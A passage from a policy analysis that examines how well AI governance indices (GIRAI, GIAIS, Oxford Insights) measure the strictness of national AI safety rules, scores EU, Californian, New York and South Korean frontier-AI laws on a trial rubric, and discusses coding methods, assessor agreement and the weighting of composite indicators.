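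### How much of a score concerns safety duties

In GIRAI's first edition, "safety, accuracy and reliability" was one of 19 equally weighted subjects. It could add only about 5 points out of 100 before the adjustment, so a country with no safety policy and a perfect record on everything else would have scored about 95. On a generous count, impact assessments, accountability and the principle of doing no harm also bear on developers, but the four subjects together still make up only about a fifth of the total.

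Adams and colleagues say that the first edition of their index did not measure the actions of big technology and AI companies or the quality of the government frameworks it recorded, both of which a club needs to know.

GIRAI's second edition distinguishes more clearly between having a framework and implementing it, but it still emphasizes different things than a club would. The Global Center on AI Governance criticizes governments for treating AI safety as a technical problem and neglecting human harms, such as misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. It reports that only 36 percent of countries have frameworks on those harms. A club worried about models that help people build biological weapons would want technical safeguards, and might give no credit for much of what GIRAI measures, such as protection for minority languages or disclosure of AI's water use.

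Only one of GIAIS's 12 dimensions covers national laws, and most of the laws listed are about cybersecurity. The entries for Malaysia and Thailand are cybersecurity acts, and Saudi Arabia's is a law against cybercrime. The American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Some other entries, including South Korea's and Canada's, are also bills. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that few laws specifically address AI safety.

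A second dimension covers technical and policy frameworks. The United States gets credit for a voluntary risk management framework, Singapore for its AI Verify testing toolkit, and the United Kingdom for its Inspect evaluation software. These are useful, but none of them obliges a developer to do anything.

The remaining ten dimensions are further away:

- Cybersecurity and recorded AI incidents make up the first pillar.
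- National safety institutes and similar bodies make up the second. Such a body can test models without having any power to stop a release.
- Research papers and patents on AI safety form another pillar. China and the United States each produced more than a quarter of the papers.
- International participation covers ten activities, such as signing the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit or having experts at a series of private dialogues.
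- The last pillar is about preparation for existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival.

Sixty percent of the existential pillar depends on government strategy, and Zeng and colleagues found no government with one, so every country scores zero on that part. The other 40 percent comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave to six AI companies for their plans to control very advanced systems. The best grade was Anthropic's D+. Four of the companies are American, one is British and one is Chinese, so Norway can't earn any of that 40 percent unless it gets a frontier AI company that does at least a mediocre job on safety.

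Zeng and colleagues name nine countries that have both a law and a framework, including New Zealand but not Singapore. Their appendix, however, lists both for Singapore and only a framework for New Zealand. This may be only a slip in the text, but if it also affected the scores, one country's score is too high and the other's is too low.

Indices that focus on AI development are even less useful for measuring strictness. Puerta Pereira lists three policy indicators among the 42 in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool: whether a country has a national AI strategy, how much AI legislation it has passed, and how often legislators mention AI. A parliament that debated a licensing law for a year and then rejected it would still generate many mentions. The tool's section on responsible AI counts submissions to six academic conferences.

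Strict rules may lower a country's score on some indicators. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index includes a measure of how well a country's laws adapt to digital business models, which companies that want lax rules might also value. The 2024 Oxford Insights index included the time businesses spend dealing with government regulation in its measures of innovation capacity. Less time probably meant a higher score, so a long safety review could have lowered a country's score.

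### Comparing scores for the same countries

Sixteen countries have published scores in both GIAIS and the announcement of GIRAI's second edition. The table lists them by GIRAI score and adds two results from Oxford Insights.

| Country | GIRAI (0–100) | GIAIS (0–100) | Oxford Insights governance pillar (0–100) | Oxford Insights overall rank (of 195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74.66 | 22.8 | 94.02 | 10 |
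| Italy | 72.71 | 27.7 | 85.77 | 25 |
| Ireland | 71.39 | 22.4 | 94.57 | 17 |
| France | 70.32 | 54.5 | 90.00 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 69.58 | 40.2 | 94.19 | 4 |
| Brazil | 63.30 | 26.0 | 78.18 | 22 |
| Chile | 61.91 | 22.1 | 53.54 | 50 |
| Australia | 56.40 | 49.3 | 79.04 | 9 |
| Japan | 55.66 | 66.6 | 80.46 | 14 |
| Canada | 55.17 | 60.1 | 76.85 | 12 |
| Colombia | 54.74 | 19.6 | 67.13 | 64 |
| United States | 53.34 | 76.0 | 82.50 | 1 |
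| South Korea | 47.69 | 70.3 | 90.73 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 45.81 | 25.9 | 71.88 | 37 |
| Singapore | 45.21 | 65.1 | 78.30 | 7 |
| China | 43.58 | 72.7 | 91.14 | 8 |

Norway ranks first of 135 countries in GIRAI and 28th of 40 in GIAIS. China is last of these 16 countries in GIRAI and second in GIAIS. Only France and Australia are among the top eight of the 16 in both indices. The other six in GIRAI are Norway, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Chile, while the other six in GIAIS are the United States, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada.

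Countries that rank high in GIRAI tend to rank low in GIAIS. The rank correlation between the two indices, which compares the order of the countries instead of their scores, is −0.51.

That figure probably exaggerates the conflict, because the sample is selective. The Global Center on AI Governance's announcement gives scores only for the leading countries in each region, so the five European countries here are GIRAI's five highest scorers in Europe. The announcement also ranks the world's top 15 countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain. Adding those three weakens the correlation to −0.40.

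Adding the other 21 countries in GIAIS would probably weaken the correlation further. India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand all score below 28 in GIAIS, and they must score below China's 43.58 in GIRAI because they aren't among Asia's top five. Their low scores in both indices would pull the correlation up, and for all 40 countries it might well be close to zero. GIAIS appeared in February 2025 and GIRAI's evidence runs to that September, but seven months of new policy can't explain why Norway and China almost swap places.

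Oxford Insights publishes results for every country in GIAIS, so selection doesn't bias that comparison. The figures below are calculated from the published scores and ranks.

| Compared | Countries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GIAIS and GIRAI | 16 | −0.51 |
| GIAIS and GIRAI, with Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom | 19 | −0.40 |
| GIAIS and Oxford Insights overall rank | 40 | 0.60 |
| GIAIS and Oxford Insights AI infrastructure | 40 | 0.69 |
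| GIAIS and Oxford Insights development and diffusion of AI | 40 | 0.67 |
| GIAIS and Oxford Insights governance | 40 | 0.20 |
| GIRAI and Oxford Insights governance | 16 | 0.36 |

GIAIS and the Oxford Insights index have an overall correlation of 0.60, which seems to come mostly from the parts of the Oxford Insights index that have little to do with rules. A country's GIAIS score is closely related to its computing power, data and AI industry, and hardly related to the quality of its AI governance as Oxford Insights judges it.

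GIAIS is supposed to show how prepared a country is for AI safety problems, but its scores largely follow how much AI the country has, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Countries with many AI researchers publish more papers on every AI topic, including safety. They also register more patents, get invited to more summits and are home to the companies that others grade. The United States and China would therefore rank near the top of such a list whatever their laws required.

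The correlation of 0.20 shows that two serious attempts to assess how countries govern AI agree very little. It can't show that GIAIS is wrong about governance, because the governance pillar isn't a measure of strictness either. The pillar rewards clear principles, good practice in the public sector and an adaptable environment for compliance. Saudi Arabia scores 93.21 on it, higher than 23 of the EU's 27 members.

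### Thirteen countries under one law

The European Union offers a test of whether a score measures how strict rules are, because its AI Act applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, rather than national regulators, enforces the act for general-purpose AI models, the kind a safety club would worry about most. A company that develops such a model therefore has the same legal duties and the same enforcer in Belgium as in France. Member states still differ in how they supervise other uses of AI, but a good measure of developers' safety duties should give them very similar scores.

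GIAIS covers 13 EU members, with scores from 17.1 for Belgium to 54.5 for France. That 37.4-point gap is more than 60 percent of the index's full range of scores. The table shows what Zeng and colleagues list for seven of the 13.

| Country | GIAIS score | Safety institution | Laws and frameworks | International activities (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 54.5 | AI evaluation centre | Self-assessment guide | 7 |
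| Germany | 49.4 | None | IT security law, AI assessment catalogue | 5 |
| Netherlands | 40.2 | None | AI impact assessment | 5 |
| Italy | 27.7 | None | None | 4 |
| Spain | 24.3 | None | None | 3 |
| Denmark | 19.1 | None | None | 0 |
| Belgium | 17.1 | None | None | 1 |

GIAIS doesn't list the AI Act for any of these EU countries, although the Act is their most important AI law and had been in force for six months when GIAIS appeared. It lists no laws for France, and instead gives France credit for a guide that helps organizations assess their own AI systems. It even omits the rules on generative AI that China, its makers' own country, introduced in 2023.

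A club with a pass mark of 50 on this scale would admit France and reject Germany, which falls 0.6 points short. A German developer would then lose access to chips because Germany had no equivalent of the evaluation centre that two French institutes agreed to set up in 2024.

EU members' scores also differ in the governance pillar of the Oxford Insights index, though by less, ranging from 70.64 for Croatia to 94.57 for Ireland. Iida and colleagues can better justify the gap, because they also assess how each government manages its own use of AI, which the AI Act leaves partly to national choice. The score may be accurate for the Croatian civil service, but it would mislead a club that used it to measure how strictly Croatia treats AI developers.

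### An Argentine crime unit

GIAIS credits nine countries with a national AI safety institution. Most of these institutions are well known, such as the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. The ninth is Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials).

The official notice that Zeng and colleagues cite for this unit is about new tools for fighting cybercrime. The unit's job is to use AI to prevent and investigate crime, not to test AI models or regulate the companies that make them. Some people, quite possibly including GIRAI's researchers, who look for government misuse of AI, would regard an AI policing unit as a risk to be governed.

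The entry seems to have raised Argentina's score considerably. Argentina took part in none of the ten international activities and has no law or framework in the list, yet it ranks 13th of 40 countries, ahead of Italy, Switzerland and Spain. Denmark also has no activities, law or framework listed, and it has no institution either. It scores 19.1 to Argentina's 27.9, so Argentina's unit could account for much of the gap. Spain gets no credit for the national agency it created in 2023 to supervise AI.

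Language may be partly to blame, because the Spanish word *seguridad* and the Chinese word *anquan* can each mean either safety or security. That would also help explain why most of the entries that should be AI safety laws are cybersecurity laws. Zeng and colleagues present the Argentine unit as an example of how varied safety institutions are. A reader could have caught the problem in a few minutes by checking the source, but few readers will check the entries for 40 countries, and the problem isn't visible in the final score.

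### What the makers could say in reply

None of these indices was offered as a test for admitting countries to anything. Zeng and colleagues say they don't want to sort countries into "paragons or laggards", and that GIAIS should help governments recognize their own deficiencies. The Global Center on AI Governance calls GIRAI a research and advocacy initiative that helps policymakers see where they need stronger laws and campaigners hold governments to their promises. Iida and colleagues argue that there are several good paths to AI readiness, and that the right one depends on the country.

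Some errors are tolerable for those purposes. GIRAI serves its purpose if it prompts a minister to ask why people in the country have no way to complain about an automated benefits decision.

Index makers can also fairly say that indices of different things should disagree. Norway may protect job applicants from biased software very well but publish few papers on AI safety. Singapore may have an excellent testing institute but few binding rights for people affected by AI. On this view, the correlation of −0.51 between GIRAI and GIAIS reflects a real pattern, in which the countries that lead on rights are mostly not the ones that lead on safety research.

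That means the two indices can disagree without one of them having to be wrong. But GIAIS's treatment of the AI Act and the Argentine crime unit is still mistaken by its own standard. Zeng and colleagues say that their pillar on laws and frameworks evaluates how complete and effective a country's AI safety instruments are. Because the pillar leaves out the AI Act, it can't do that for 13 of the index's 40 countries.

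The indices' records may be more useful to a club than their scores. GIRAI's researchers gathered more than 68,000 data points and noted whether each framework was binding. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 were not binding. A club official reviewing an application could use these records to find the few binding instruments that apply to developers, and then read them.

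## Defining and scoring the stringency of AI safety rules

A club official who has found a country's binding AI rules still has to judge how strict they are. The EPS index compares environmental rules by the price they put on pollution, but an index of AI stringency would need a different basis for comparison.

### Four candidates for a common unit

Researchers could compare strictness in dollars by estimating what each country's rules would cost the same hypothetical developer and ranking countries by the total. But compliance costs can also rise for reasons unrelated to what a law demands. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lawmakers wrote that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. A cost-based index would have counted those delays as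 extra strictness.

Companies can also spend money on compliance that does little for safety. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticizes South Korea's AI statute for requiring "process-heavy reporting rather than performance-based oversight". If that's right, Korean developers could spend a lot on paperwork without making their models any safer. A law can also constrain a developer at almost no extra cost. If a developer already tests its models thoroughly, making those tests compulsory stops it from dropping them when a competitor gets ahead.

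Measuring stringency by its cost to developers captures delay, which a list of legal duties can easily miss. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a 30-day regulatory delay would cost the developer $300 million, probably far more than the salaries of everyone who works on the safety report.

The level of risk that a country permits is much closer to what the club cares about, and ceilings like those Wasil and colleagues propose would express it as a number. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but it sets no numerical ceiling and doesn't otherwise specify how low the risk has to be (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

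A ceiling on risk would also be very hard to check. Even if every release of a model were an independent trial with the same risk, a regulator would need about 300,000 releases without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000. Risk estimates would have to come from expert judgement instead, and optimistic experts in a lax country could report a lower risk than cautious experts in a strict one.

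CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* describes Chinese requirements from 2024 that set a numerical minimum for training data. Developers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent of them must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information. An assessor could easily compare that with another country's 98 percent minimum. But the listed risks include content that undermines socialist core values, so a government could raise the minimum without making a model less useful to someone building a pathogen.

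Stringency could also be measured by the expected fine, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the European Commission's maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and South Korea's is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. But if the Commission imposed its maximum on one violator in 1,000 and California imposed its maximum on every violator, the expected fines would be $300,000 and $1 million, and California would be the greater deterrent. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2, 2026, so there is little history from which to estimate the chance of a fine.

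Even a reliable estimate of the expected fine wouldn't show what the fine punishes. A large penalty for missing paperwork makes companies careful about paperwork, but not necessarily about safety. Still, the expected fine helps an assessor judge whether ignoring the duties would be profitable, which can't be determined from the duties alone.

The last candidate is the evidence that a developer must produce before it goes ahead, which is the basis of affirmative safety. Evidence has no natural unit. Nobody knows how many hours of outside testing are equivalent to one good analysis of a model's internal workings, and a safety case of 1,000 pages may be weaker than one of 30 pages that describes a decisive experiment. But an assessor can ask of any regime whether a developer can release a model when the evidence is inconclusive. It can't under affirmative safety, but it usually can under the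 AI Act, because developers of general-purpose models have to test and document them but don't need approval before release.

### A trial score

Because stringency has no common unit, an assessor has to rely on features visible in the law. The trial score below gives up to 3 points for each of seven features, for a maximum of 21. It counts only binding duties that are in force, apply to developers of general-purpose models, and concern serious risks. The number of operations is the total computing used to train a model.

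| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | None | Only those well above 10^26 operations | From about 10^26 operations | From 10^25 operations or fewer |
| Risk assessment | Not required | Required, with no duty to act on it | Required, by the developer's own method | Required, by an official or state-of-the-art standard |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required, by a tester the developer picks | Government can examine the model | Required before release |
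| Incident reports | Not required | Some reporting to government, no fixed deadline | Deadline longer than 72 hours | Deadline of 72 hours or less |
| Power over release | None | Government can order a developer to end a violation | Government can withdraw a model | Government must approve each release |
| Maximum penalty | None | Under $1 million | $1 million or more, or criminal charges | A share of worldwide revenue |
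| Burden of proof | Entirely on the regulator | Developer must document its safety measures | Developer must prove some points | Developer must prove safety first |

Three of the regimes below had binding duties of this kind in force in December 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its score applies from that date.

| Feature, December 2026 | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | South Korea |
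|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations (3) | Over 10^26 (2) | Over 10^26 (2) | 10^26 or more (2) |
| Risk assessment | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing (3) | Developer's own published framework (2) | Developer's own published framework (2) | Risk management plan (2) |
| Outside testing | AI Office can test the model (2) | Not required (0) | Not required (0) | Not required (0) |
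| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" (1) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk (2) | 72 hours (3) | Reports on safety measures, no incident deadline (1) |
| Power over release | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall (2) | None (0) | None (0) | Corrective and suspension orders (1) |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (3) | $1 million per violation (2) | $1 million, then $3 million (2) | 30 million won (1) |
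| Burden of proof | Developer must prove that a model over the threshold is an exception (2) | Developer must publish its measures (1) | Developer must publish its measures (1) | Developer must report its measures (1) |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

US federal policy, Japan, the United Kingdom and China all score 0. Prabhakar and colleagues, who surveyed national policies up to August 15, 2026, found no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States, where the federal government relies on voluntary standards, procurement and agencies' existing powers. Japan's statute has no penalties for private firms. The British government asks existing regulators to apply common principles in their own sectors, and has an institute that evaluates advanced models. China has many binding rules, but they mostly concern the content AI services generate.

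A zero means that the country has no rule of the kind the score measures. Other laws may still restrict what a developer can do. For example, data protection law applies to an AI agent that handles medical records in London.

### The law behind the table

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to test models, restrict them and fine developers began a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. An assessor who gives the EU full marks in December 2026 therefore credits it for duties that developers of some older models don't yet have to meet.

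The Commission's power over release is also a little weaker than it looks. Under the act, it may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request faces a fine. But no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

The developer bears the burden of proof only when it seeks exemption from the extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. Once a model passes 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses such a risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the extra duties apply if the Commission finds the argument too weak. Proving that a model should be exempt is much easier than proving that a dangerous model is safe.

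The July 2026 amendments show why it can be hard to say whether a regime has become stricter. They postponed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices to August 2, 2028. They also softened companies' duty to make sure staff understand AI. But from December 2, 2026, they ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Whether the EU's overall score should go up or down depends on the weight given to each change, so Brunel and Levinson's problem of multidimensionality arises here within a single law. The trial score doesn't change, because the delays don't affect the duties on frontier developers.

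California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York has rewritten its own law to match it more closely. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026), the heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, which must publish a safety framework and adhere to it. A developer is large if its revenue was over $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue would therefore be exempt from those duties, even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country.

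New York's final amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Both the old and new maximums get 2 points in the trial score. Narrower scoring bands would distinguish them, but would also turn small differences in fines into differences in rank.

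Some of New York's law on frontier AI has not been written yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator has broad authority to write and enforce rules. The regime could therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature, and an assessor would have to reassess it each time the regulator issued a rule.

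South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It has separate rules for "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, and for "high-impact" AI, which operates in critical areas. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists human oversight and a user protection plan among the high-impact duties. An assessor who treated these duties as applying to all frontier developers would overstate how strictly Korea regulates those developers.

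Korea's science ministry is also giving companies time to adjust. For at least a year, it is generally holding off on investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. After that, corrective orders will still come before penalties, and the 30-million-won fine is for persistent non-compliance, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. Korea still gets its point for penalties in the trial score because the law provides for them.

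### Judgments that change the order

California is only one point ahead of South Korea. An assessor who considered Korean suspension orders as good as a power to withdraw a model would give South Korea another point, creating a tie. Larger changes come from deciding which rules to count.

The United States scores 0 and ties for last if the club counts only federal law. Counting California's law raises the score to 9, ahead of South Korea. One argument for including state law is that several of the leading developers are based in California, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The argument against is that the club would be making a deal with the federal government, which can't promise that California will keep its law. The club would also have to check how far a state's rules apply to developers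 based in other states.

Congress could also override state AI laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If such a law replaced California's published frameworks and reporting deadlines with little more than a power to block models, the American score might fall below 9, even though many people would call the new regime stricter.

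Voluntary schemes are harder to score. Under the scheme President Trump created in June 2026, American officials can see some models before release, which is more than the AI Act guarantees. But they have no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). An assessor who scored the scheme as if it were law would give it 3 points for outside testing, and would add another 2 for the government's voluntary risk management framework.

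Nobody outside the process can say how many points to add for the models covered. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline but won't disclose its contents or say when companies will start using it. The federal total under this reading is between 5 and 8, and at 8 a voluntary scheme would tie with South Korea's statute. Japan and the United Kingdom would likewise gain points for their guidance and testing.

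Counting content rules as AI safety rules changes the scores most. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model. Providers that could sway public opinion must carry out security assessments and file details of their algorithms for government review. They must also report illegal content to the authorities. Penalties include fines, suspension of the service and criminal charges. If all of this counts as AI safety regulation, China scores 15 points instead of 0, one point behind the EU. An assessor who thinks the filing process amounts to a licence would add a point, giving China the same score as the EU.

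A club that worries about catastrophic risks would probably leave these rules out, although some content rules are also safety rules. For example, a rule that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb is the kind of safeguard the club wants. The same review that checks for political criticism could in principle check for bomb-making instructions.

| What the assessor counts | Resulting order |
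|---|---|
| Binding safety duties in force in December 2026 | EU 16, California 9, South Korea 8, all others 0 |
| The same, with California's law counted for the United States | EU 16, United States 9, South Korea 8, all others 0 |
| Laws that have been signed but are not yet in force | EU 16, New York 10, California 9, South Korea 8, all others 0 |
| US voluntary schemes, scored as if they were law | EU 16, California 9, South Korea 8, US federal 5–8, all others 0 |
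| Chinese content rules | EU 16, China 15, California 9, South Korea 8, all others 0 |

The EU comes first every time, a more robust result than any index in the previous section offers. The club could learn from the table that the EU has the most complete set of legal powers here, but not whether a score of 16 is strict enough or whether California, New York and South Korea really differ. Adding up the scores also gives every feature equal weight and counts the step from 0 to 1 the same as the step from 2 to 3. New York scores higher than the EU on incident reports because its deadline is a number of hours, although the EU's "without undue delay" could turn out to be quicker.

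### A more careful way to code national rules

The trial score leaves many decisions to the assessor, including which documents to read. Prabhakar and colleagues have designed a much more thorough procedure that deals with several of these problems before scoring starts. They assess a country's whole portfolio of official instruments, which can include laws, executive orders, strategies, guidance and budgets. An assessor who scored only the best-known law would miss a later regulation that weakened it.

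The assessor first chooses a cutoff date, lists every instrument in force or adopted by then, and freezes the list. Freezing the list prevents anyone from adding a document later to raise a disappointing score, and using the same cutoff date for every country keeps the scores comparable. The AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, from the University of Zurich, has an Australian entry from March 2026 and an EU entry from June 2025, before the amendments. The summaries are useful for reference, but anyone who scored countries from them would be comparing different years.

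The assessor must also say in advance whether state or provincial laws count. By default they don't, so the American score would exclude California's and New York's laws. Any later change in the law produces a new version of the portfolio, and the old score stays on record with its date.

The framework has 25 criteria in five categories:

- AI risk governance and safety, with five criteria such as safety standards, outside auditing and human oversight.
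- Effectiveness and feasibility, with six, including enforceability and whether an institution has the staff and authority to act.
- Comprehensiveness and scope, with five, such as whether the rules follow AI from design to retirement.
- User rights, protection and agency, with four, including privacy and fairness.
- Socioeconomic impact and innovation, with five, including economic growth and public trust.

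Each criterion has several sub-criteria, which the assessor scores from 1 to 5. A 1 means a proper search found no relevant provision. A 2 means a vague acknowledgement of the issue, with no specific commitment or responsible body. A 3 means a concrete provision that may lack important details, and a 4 means clear provisions that cover the main points. A 5 means a fully specified response, including who acts, by what procedure and, where relevant, how the rule is enforced. The assessor must cite the provision that supports each score.

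Prabhakar and colleagues separate a rule's legal force from its detail. Their example applies the sub-criterion for legal status only to each jurisdiction's main AI-specific instrument. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both get 5 because they are binding primary legislation, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gets 2 because it is voluntary official guidance. They stress that the Singaporean text may explain a safety practice better than a broadly worded statute does, and that the example does not show how well any of the three works.

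Legal status has little direct effect on the total score. With the default weights, each category makes up a fifth of the total, enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and legal status is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability. It therefore makes up at most 1/120 of the total, and moving from Singapore's 2 to Korea's 5 adds no more than 0.025 points on the five-point scale. Binding law may also raise a country's score on other sub-criteria, such as sanctions, but a club would want legal status to count for much more.

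The safety category has the same problem on a larger scale. A country with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.2, while a country with 5 for safety and 1 for everything else would average 1.8. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category scores. They also allow different weights if researchers announce and justify them before scoring and also report the default result. A club could therefore rely on the safety and enforceability results alone.

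### Missing evidence

When an assessor can't establish whether a provision exists, Prabhakar and colleagues label the sub-criterion "not scorable". The assessor leaves it out of the average and reports what share of the sub-criteria received a score. This is fairer than giving a 1, which would penalize a government for having rules that are hard to find or translate.

The White House has a framework for testing AI models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government hasn't released it. An assessor therefore can't mark the framework absent, but can't cite its provisions either.

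Leaving unscorable sub-criteria out of the average can raise a country's score. Suppose a criterion has four sub-criteria and a country gets 5, 4 and 3 on the first three. If the fourth cannot be scored, the average is 4. If the assessor had found that the country had no provision on the fourth and scored it 1, the average would have been 3.25. A government with weak rules could therefore score higher by keeping them secret than by publishing them. This flaw is minor in a research project that prints the coverage rate beside the score, but it would be serious for a club assessing applicants, unless the club required them to publish enough of their rules for an assessor to score nearly everything.

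### Whether two assessors would agree

Prabhakar and colleagues haven't yet had several assessors score complete national portfolios, and they publish no ranking of the eight jurisdictions. They say that their procedure lets others check an assessment but doesn't establish that the rubric is reliable or valid. They also list tests of the weights and comparisons with enforcement records as future work. Their example of legal status is weak evidence of reliability, since almost any lawyer would agree that a statute is binding and guidance isn't. Assessors will find it harder to agree on whether a provision is "clear" or merely "partial".

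To measure agreement between assessors, they recommend that two assessors score the same portfolio separately and that researchers calculate the agreement before the assessors discuss their differences. For two assessors, they recommend weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and treats a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For larger groups, they recommend a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

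Correcting for chance matters a lot when most countries have few rules. Suppose that two assessors answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a country has a certain duty. Each answers yes to 20, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If each had chosen their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so here it is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5.

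In this example, both assessors found a duty in only 12 cases, and in another 16 only one of them did. Most of their agreement came from cases where neither found a duty, but a club deciding on an application would care mainly about the 28 cases where at least one did.

Prabhakar and colleagues consider rubrics for grading AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks the closest parallel to their method, because these also use tiers and show the basis for each grade. Grading countries is harder because the same practice may be a legal duty in one and a recommendation in another, and the evidence may be spread over dozens of documents in several languages. The researchers expect a full assessment to take considerable time.

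A language model could do much of that reading quickly, and researchers could test it in the same way, by comparing its scores with those of legal experts who had worked separately. A model could be consistent but wrong, for example if it misclassified cybersecurity laws as AI safety laws every time. Two models trained on much the same text might also make the same error, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent lawyers.

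More accurate reading of the rules, by people or machines, would help settle close calls, such as whether a Korean suspension order is as strong as a power to withdraw a model. But two assessors who agreed on what the Chinese rules say could still score them 15 points apart if one counted content control as AI safety and the other didn't. The club would have to decide whether content control counts and write that into the scoring rules before the first application arrived.

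## Turning indicators into a pass mark

Once the club has settled which rules count, it must turn dozens of separate judgments into a yes or a no. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes how index makers usually put indicators on a common scale, deal with missing data, choose weights, combine the results, and check how much the answer depends on those choices. The handbook recommends composite scores for starting discussion. A club would add a cut-off, so technical choices that few readers of a ranking notice could decide whether a country gets chips.

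### Relative scales and fixed standards

Index makers most often use min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. For a country with a raw value of x, the formula is:

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose four countries have 2, 4, 6 and 10 safety inspectors for each frontier developer. They score 0, 25, 50 and 100. If a fifth country with 42 inspectors per developer joins the index, the country with 6 falls from 50 to 10, even though its staff and laws have not changed.

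Other common scales have the same weakness. Standardization subtracts the average across all countries and divides by the standard deviation, so a country's score can change when other countries' values change. The EPS index's percentile thresholds also depend on what other governments have done.

Scoring by rank can produce stranger results. In an OECD example, seven indicators each rank four countries, and a country gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Country A has 13 points, B has 12, C has 11 and D has 6. If D leaves and the points become 2, 1 and 0, the order of the other three reverses, with C on 8, B on 7 and A on 6.

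With a fixed standard, the index maker compares each country with a target instead. If the club decides that ten inspectors per developer are enough, the original four countries score 20, 40, 60 and 100, no matter which other countries join. An applicant can work out its own score, and it can't fail just because another country hired more inspectors.

Somebody has to justify the number ten, and the target can go out of date as AI changes. A relative scale tightens by itself when other countries become stricter, but it also loosens when they all become laxer, which is the race the club wants to prevent. The club would do better with fixed standards that it revises on announced dates.

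### What the weights do

In a weighted average, the weights work as exchange rates. If binding duties have a weight of 40 percent and enforcement has 20 percent, a country can offset a two-point loss on enforcement with a one-point gain on duties. The OECD points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, which is different from setting an exchange rate.

Index makers can ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators, which works for up to about a dozen indicators. They can also have experts compare indicators two at a time, or derive the weights from statistical patterns. Under a method called "benefit of the doubt", each country's score uses the weights that favour it most. This is diplomatically useful because no government can complain that other weights would have given it a higher score. But it would reward a country with a good statute and no inspectors by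 counting the statute heavily.

The handbook applies several weighting methods to a United Nations index of technological achievement, using eight indicators and 23 countries. South Korea ranks 5th with equal weights and 2nd with paired comparisons. Norway ranks 12th with equal weights, 5th under benefit of the doubt and 16th with paired comparisons.

Weights that everyone agrees on may still not have the expected effect. Suppose enforcement and duties each make up a quarter of a score. If applicant countries all score between 40 and 50 on enforcement but anywhere from 0 to 100 on duties, two countries' total scores can differ by at most 2.5 points because of enforcement and by up to 25 because of duties.

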